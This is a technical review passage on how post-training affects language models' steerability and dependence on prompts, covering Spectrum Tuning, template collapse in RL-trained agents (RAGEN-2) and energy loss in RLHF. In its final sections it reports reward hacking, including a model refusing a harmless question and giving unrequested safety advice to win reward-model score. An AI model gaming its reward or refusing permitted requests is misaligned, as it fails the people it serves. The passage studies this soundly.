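Sorensen and colleagues tested the trained models on tasks from separate data sources. On multiple-choice tasks, loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy on these tasks improved in three comparisons, fell in two and showed no significant difference in ten. On free-text tasks, loss was better in four comparisons, worse in one and tied in 28. The method therefore mostly preserved the base model's steerability rather than increasing it.

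It did improve the ability to follow a description without examples. On 22 tasks such as naming a prime number or a make of car, Sorensen and colleagues generated 100 answers and counted the distinct valid ones.

| Prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

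The base models gave varied answers, but these were often invalid when the models were given only a description. The instruction-tuned models usually gave valid answers but repeated themselves.

Sorensen and colleagues also applied the method to the instruction-tuned models, to test whether it can restore steerability that a model has already lost. The models' free-text loss fell from 30% above that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models to 5% above, and their multiple-choice loss fell from 2.6 times the standard models' level to 1.08 times. The training therefore reversed most of the damage, which agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on human answers can bring a model's variety close to the human level.

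A small amount of training on single right answers can also reduce variety considerably without a similar drop in steerability. In one of the control experiments, Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on 3,900 sequences of capability tasks, using the same format. With three examples in the prompt, these models produced 21.2 distinct valid answers, compared with 37.2 for the base models. But their free-text loss was only about 2% higher, and their multiple-choice loss was lower.

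Spectrum Tuning does not produce a good chat assistant. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the Spectrum-Tuned Gemma scored 0.41, about the same as the base model's 0.44 and far below the instruction-tuned version's 0.81. All the models in the study had 14 billion parameters or fewer.

### Chat formatting and the history of a game

Instruction-tuned models are trained for conversation, so a long list of examples may put them at a disadvantage. Sorensen and colleagues tried a plain prompt and two chat formats for each instruction-tuned model and kept the one that worked best. Gemma and Qwen did best with a detailed chat format. Llama did best with the plain prompt, which its base model also used, so the Llama comparison isn't affected by a difference in format. It shows less harm than the Gemma and Qwen comparisons, but the instruction-tuned Llama still had higher loss than its base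 model on most of the free-text test tasks.

A larger study, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), controlled for format more thoroughly. It used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games, and measured the correlation between the predicted probabilities and people's choices. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It still did better about five times as often as the post-trained model when both received the same plain prompt, and also when both received the chat format.

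The results by round are more relevant to steerability, because only the prompts after the first round show what each player has done so far.

| Game | First round: base wins, post-trained wins | Later rounds: base wins, post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32, 61 | 82, 4 |
| Negotiation | 33, 39 | 56, 1 |
| Persuasion | 23, 30 | 31, 8 |

We would expect this pattern if post-trained models start with good general expectations but learn too little from the history. Shapira and colleagues offer a related explanation, that post-training shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. In one-off games, where people's choices were fairly close to game theory's predictions, the post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons. In repeated games people also retaliate and build reputations, so later rounds differ from the first in more than prompt length. The results therefore don't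 show how much of the reversal comes from weak learning and how much from wrong expectations about repeated play.

Psychology experiments give a similar but smaller result. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers a participant's whole session, so the model's context includes earlier responses when it predicts the next one. Base models predicted participants' responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

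Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence could explain the gap. Accuracy fell after post-training, which would not have happened if the models had only become more certain of the same answers. The gap has also grown across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Still, the comparison doesn't separate what a model learns about one participant from its predictions about people in general. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality and other characteristics made almost no difference to the predictions of either base or post-trained models.

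Further training on human behaviour can improve these predictions. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of experiments, was 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting responses in new tasks.

### Separating preference training from the other stages

The instruction-tuned models in these comparisons had undergone both supervised fine-tuning and preference or reward training. Sorensen and colleagues left comparing the two stages to future work.

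In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested the methods separately, though they steered models with explicit instructions instead of examples. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, for example one favouring individual choice and the other favouring obligations to a group. They trained models to prefer one side, then told them to answer according to each side in turn. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

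Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all reduced steerability. For DPO and RLHF, the loss was greater with a weaker KL penalty. The loss also extended to topics absent from training. When steering failed on the multiple-choice questions, the model gave the answer it had learned to prefer, whichever side the instruction named. Preference optimisation can therefore cause this failure on its own, at least when the preferences consistently favour one side. The loss appeared later when models answered in their own words than when they answered multiple-choice questions, and some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it.

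The failure resembles the prompt-blind bonus in the film example. Training raised the probability of one side's answers on questions without instructions, and the increase carried over to prompts with instructions to give the opposite answers.

Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which answer expressed a given view. Performance on this task often fell along with steerability, so they concluded that the models were mostly unable to identify the requested answer, rather than unwilling to give it. But a model that always picks its preferred answer would fail this test even if it still knew which answer expressed the view.

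A second experiment suggests that the models had not lost the knowledge completely. Dierking and colleagues took versions of Llama 3.1 whose recognition and steerability had fallen almost to zero and trained them briefly on recognition questions. Both measures rose above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their preferred side when given no instruction. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery.

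The closest stage-by-stage evidence from Olmo 3 concerns steering a model by altering its internal activity rather than the prompt. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) reports a steering score that fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after DPO in the Instruct line, then to 0.3 in the final model. In the Think line, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 between the same two stages, but rose to 6.4 in the final model, after reinforcement learning.

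## Language-model agents whose reasoning stops depending on the input

Reward training can make a model's outputs less dependent on the prompt while leaving them as varied as before, or more so. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues found this in language models that write out their reasoning before they act. It is the clearest counterexample to the idea that training trades variety for responsiveness to the prompt. The result comes from training on games, mathematical problems and other tasks that a program can score, and the evidence from preference training is weaker.

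### The agents and their tasks

An agent in this study is a language model that works in turns. It reads the state of a task, writes some reasoning, chooses an action and then sees the result. Wang and colleagues mostly trained Qwen2.5-3B, for up to 400 rounds, using PPO, GRPO and two variants of GRPO. A standard round had eight prompts and 16 attempts at each. The objective combined the task reward with a KL penalty and a bonus for entropy. There were seven environments:

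| Environment | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | push boxes onto targets in a grid, without being able to pull them back | 1 per box on a target, 10 for finishing, −0.1 per action |
| FrozenLake | cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole | 1 for reaching the goal |
| MetaMathQA | solve a mathematical problem, with retries | 1, halved at each retry |
| Countdown | combine given numbers to reach a target | 1, or 0.1 for the right numbers with the wrong result |
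| SearchQA | answer a question by searching for documents | correctness and efficiency |
| WebShop | buy a product that fits a description | how well the product fits |
| DeepCoder | write a program | number of tests passed |

Wang and colleagues measured output entropy and mutual information for the reasoning text, excluding the action. The two measures give the same four combinations as in the dog and tie example. The last column describes what each combination might look like in Sokoban.

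| Entropy | Mutual information | Name | Reasoning about a puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | diverse reasoning | several different plans, all specific to the puzzle |
| high | low | template collapse | many versions of advice that would fit any puzzle |
| low | high | compressed reasoning | the same specific plan every time |
| low | low | low-entropy collapse | one stock sentence for every puzzle |

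### Recovering the prompt from the reasoning

Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information by scoring each reasoning text under every prompt in the training batch. They compare the text's log-probability under its own prompt with the log of its average probability across all the prompts.

A simpler measure, retrieval accuracy, is the share of texts that are more probable under the prompt that produced them than under any of the other prompts. If the texts were boilerplate that didn't depend on the prompt, accuracy would fall to chance, which is 12.5% for eight prompts and 1.6% for 64.

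In this invented example, there are three prompts and one text for each. The log-probabilities are in nats.

| Text written for | Under prompt 1 | Under prompt 2 | Under prompt 3 | Own prompt minus mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −20 | −25 | −26 | 1.09 |
| Prompt 2 | −24 | −19 | −23 | 1.07 |
| Prompt 3 | −15 | −16 | −16 | −0.45 |

For the first text, the mixture is log[(e⁻²⁰ + e⁻²⁵ + e⁻²⁶)/3] = −21.09, which is 1.09 below the text's score under its own prompt. The third text is boilerplate that is likely under every prompt and slightly more likely under prompt 1 than under its own, so retrieval accuracy is two out of three. The estimated mutual information is the average of the last column, 0.57 nats per text. Wang and colleagues usually divide by text length. Their main version also divides by the spread of scores within the batch and smooths the result over training rounds.

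The method needs no extra model, but it has two limits. The estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of prompts, which is 1.10 nats for three prompts and 2.08 for eight. Once a text clearly belongs to one prompt in the batch, making it more specific does not raise the estimate. The method also counts any trace of the prompt, so an agent that copied out the Sokoban grid and then ignored it would score very well.

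### Varied reasoning that fits any prompt

In ordinary training runs, the estimate of mutual information fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. In one set of Sokoban results, when each run was most successful, the ordinary run had a retrieval accuracy of 54% and an entropy estimate of 2.76, compared with 84% and 1.64 for a run with the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose. The ordinary run's reasoning was more varied but less closely tied to the puzzle. It had lost only part of its dependence on the input at that point, since 54% is far above chance for eight prompts. The run's success rate later fell below 1%.

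Checking the format of the answers would not have revealed the problem, because some runs with low mutual information produced almost perfectly formatted output. Reasoning became shorter during training in all eight runs that Wang and colleagues examined for length, including one that used their remedy, so shorter reasoning does not by itself indicate template collapse.

*GTR* (2025) reports a similar failure, "thought collapse", in agents that work from images. Reasoning became irrational or templated in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and neither the larger size nor longer training prevented this. *GTR* attributes the collapse to rewards that depend only on the final action. Such a reward is the same whether the reasoning was useful or was boilerplate that happened to precede a good move. The paper proposes using a second model to correct the agent's reasoning during training.

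Wang and colleagues also compared runs with different strengths of KL penalty, entropy bonus and filtering. The best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while measures of entropy had rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information therefore predicted success better than entropy did, but it left most of the variation unexplained. Part of its correlation with success may also arise because filtering tended to raise both.

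### Why similar rewards weaken the signal

The explanation that Wang and colleagues give starts with the task gradient, the part of each update that comes from the reward. For one prompt, it is the average over attempts of

(reward − average reward) × direction that makes the attempt more probable

Like the scores in GRPO, this is zero if every attempt earns the same reward. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

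size of task gradient ≤ √(variance of the reward for this prompt) × C

where C is the root-mean-square size of the directions. The KL penalty and entropy bonus do not use the reward, so their gradients can remain large when the task gradient is small. Wang and colleagues treat the task gradient as signal and these other terms as a form of noise. When the signal is weak, they argue, the other terms dominate the update and wear away the differences between prompts.

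They tested the first part of this argument by sorting prompts into six groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew steadily with reward variance, while the combined gradient of the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six groups.

In a more direct experiment on Sokoban, they trained four models, each on only one quarter of the prompts in every round.

| Prompts used | Range of reward variance | Success | Mutual information estimate | Entropy |
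|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4 to 5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 to 4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 0.0 to 0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 0.0 to 0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

A model trained on prompts with almost no differences in reward has little to learn from, so its low success rate is unsurprising. The steady fall in mutual information is better evidence for the explanation. Entropy did not fall steadily and was nearly as high in the last row as in the first.

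### Which term erases the differences

The experiment shows that low reward variance reduces mutual information, but not that the KL and entropy terms are responsible. In theory, the two terms should have different effects. If all outputs for a prompt earn the same reward and only the KL penalty applies, the optimum is the reference model, whose reasoning still depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that a model that stays close enough to the reference model on every prompt keeps nearly the same mutual information.

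An entropy bonus does reduce the dependence. If its weight is λ, the best distribution for equal rewards becomes

p(z|x) ∝ p_ref(z|x)^(β/(β+λ))

where z is the reasoning text. The prompt's effect on the log-odds shrinks by the factor β/(β+λ). Suppose the reference model chooses one of two lines of reasoning with probability 0.9 for one prompt and 0.1 for another. With λ = β, these probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Output entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.81 bits, and mutual information falls from 0.53 to 0.19 bits. This is a small step towards template collapse, and the objective itself produces it.

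The training curves fit this explanation less well. Estimates of mutual information fell sharply in the baseline run but held steady when Wang and colleagues used KL or entropy regularisation as a remedy. If those terms were the main cause, strengthening them should have made the collapse worse. Training without either term would help settle the question.

Random error in the task gradient could be another cause. Wang and colleagues show that if updates are pure noise, the expected squared distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. Such drift could damage the model's use of its input even without the KL and entropy terms. GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 15 of 16 attempts at a Sokoban puzzle get the same reward and the other takes one extra action, which lowers its reward by 0.1, that attempt gets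 a score of −3.87. It would get the same score if its reward were 10 points lower.

An experiment on FrozenLake suggests that noise contributes to the problem. As Wang and colleagues made the environment more random, success and mutual information fell and entropy rose. Random slips also create differences in reward unrelated to the agent's reasoning, so high reward variance does not always mean a useful signal.

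### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The remedy is to leave out prompts whose attempts all earn similar rewards. In each round, Wang and colleagues rank the prompts by reward variance and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. If the variances of eight prompts are 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the method keeps the first two, which account for 90%, and drops the other six. On Sokoban, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight. Each round also took 26% to 41% less time because fewer attempts entered the update.

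The table gives the highest success rate during training, in percent, without filtering and then with it.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9, 28.9 | 67.0, 77.9 | 92.6, 93.2 | 97.9, 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1, 21.1 | 70.9, 67.9 | 91.2, 92.4 | 95.7, 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4, 47.3 | 85.0, 84.4 | 84.0, 95.7 | 97.7, 98.0 |
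| Llama3.2-3B, PPO | 24.4, 43.2 | 84.6, 84.4 | 86.1, 89.8 | 99.2, 98.0 |

Across all models and algorithms in this comparison, filtering improved 30 of 40 results, worsened eight and left two unchanged. Most of the losses were about a point or less. But the size of the gains is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report results for PPO training of the 3B model on Sokoban several times, apparently with the same settings, but the gain from filtering ranges from 8 to about 20 points.

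Filtering works best when reward variance differs greatly between prompts. On Sokoban, the standard deviation of the variances was larger than their mean. In a FrozenLake run with GRPO, it was only a third of the mean. Filtering lowered success by 5 points in that run, probably because it discarded useful prompts.

Higher success did not always come with higher mutual information. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept every prompt but used only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the estimate of mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In another set of runs, the most successful filter raised success to 45%, from 17% without filtering, but lowered retrieval accuracy from 54% to 36%. Filtering by the length of the reasoning gave a retrieval accuracy of 91% but a success rate of only 16%. An agent can act well even when its reasoning is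 fairly generic, and reasoning that can be matched to its prompt does not always help it succeed.

### Low reward variance in preference training

The link between reward variance and the task gradient also holds for learned rewards. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the outputs the language model is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it is ten times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. A reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can therefore be a worse teacher than a less accurate one whose scores are spread more widely.

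*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit for DPO. The predicted probability that people would choose one output over another varies across pairs of outputs for the same prompt. The gradient for that prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance. In an experiment with human annotations, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them.

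Both theorems limit how much a model can learn from a prompt. Neither covers how a weak signal affects the outputs' dependence on their prompts, so they carry over only the first step of the argument in *RAGEN-2*.

### Energy loss and reward hacking

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They used PPO and reward models trained on preference data to train four language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for conversation and summarising. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score from the reward model without giving people what they want. In one of their examples, a model responds to a harmless question by refusing to answer and giving safety advice.

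Each layer of a language model turns one list of numbers into another. The "energy" of a list is the sum of its absolute values, and a layer's energy loss is the energy going in minus the energy coming out, averaged over the tokens of a response. In the final layer, energy loss rose steadily during PPO in all four models. In conversations, it was especially high for responses that GPT-4 classed as reward hacking. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's classification in 97.5% of 200 cases.

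To measure how closely a response depends on its context, Miao and colleagues compared its perplexity with and without the prompt. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means that the text is easier to predict. The measure is

(perplexity without prompt − perplexity with prompt) / perplexity without prompt

If the prompt lowers the perplexity from 10 to 4, the result is 0.6. In the three models tested this way, responses with excessive energy loss depended less on their prompts.

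Length may account for part of this result, because many of the hacked responses were very long. Later words in a long response are easy to predict from earlier ones, so the prompt adds less information per token. For example, a 50-token response with 0.4 nats per token and a 200-token response with 0.1 nats per token both contain 20 nats of information about the prompt. The link between hacking and irrelevance is also partly a matter of definition, because GPT-4's instructions listed straying from the question as one sign of hacking.

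### What the energy-loss theorem assumes

Miao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem that places an upper limit on mutual information:

I(X;Y) ≤ average of (energy loss + offset)² / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

The proof treats each layer as a deterministic function and approximates the distribution of its output by a bell curve of width σ in the output's energy. Under these assumptions, a rise in energy loss lowers the limit as long as the loss stays below a threshold.

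This conclusion does not follow for a general rise in energy loss. The offset is defined as minus the average energy loss, so the average in the formula is the variance of the energy loss. Adding the same amount to every response's energy loss therefore leaves the limit unchanged. The theorem also cannot be correct in general. If the variance and σ² are both 0.01, the limit is −0.88 nats, but mutual information is never negative. A second version, which uses the energy of the layer's output, has the same problem.

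Miao and colleagues apply the same limit to output entropy by assuming that the prompt completely determines the output. H(Y|X) is then zero, so mutual information equals the total entropy of the outputs. Template collapse cannot occur in such a model because it requires varied outputs for a single prompt.

The case for energy loss as a warning sign therefore rests on the experiments. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further and calls the accompanying fall in energy a reliable signal that a model has discarded the user's context. The experiments support an association, but they do not show how often the signal would be wrong.

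Penalising changes in energy loss improved the models. With Llama3-8B on general requests, GPT-4 preferred the new method in 68% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and preferred ordinary PPO in 12%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 51% and 20%, and human judges gave similar results. These comparisons measure the quality of the responses, not how much the responses depend on the prompt.

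The study makes it plausible that preference training can weaken the connection between prompt and response. It does not establish template collapse, because Miao and colleagues did not measure whether responses to the same prompt stayed varied. The cause may also differ from the one proposed in *RAGEN-2*. Miao and colleagues list PPO with a KL penalty as a separate method, so their ordinary PPO runs presumably had no such penalty to pull the model away from its input. A reward model that favours long or cautious answers to any question would be enough to weaken the connection, since it acts like the prompt-independent bonus in the theory of tilted distributions.
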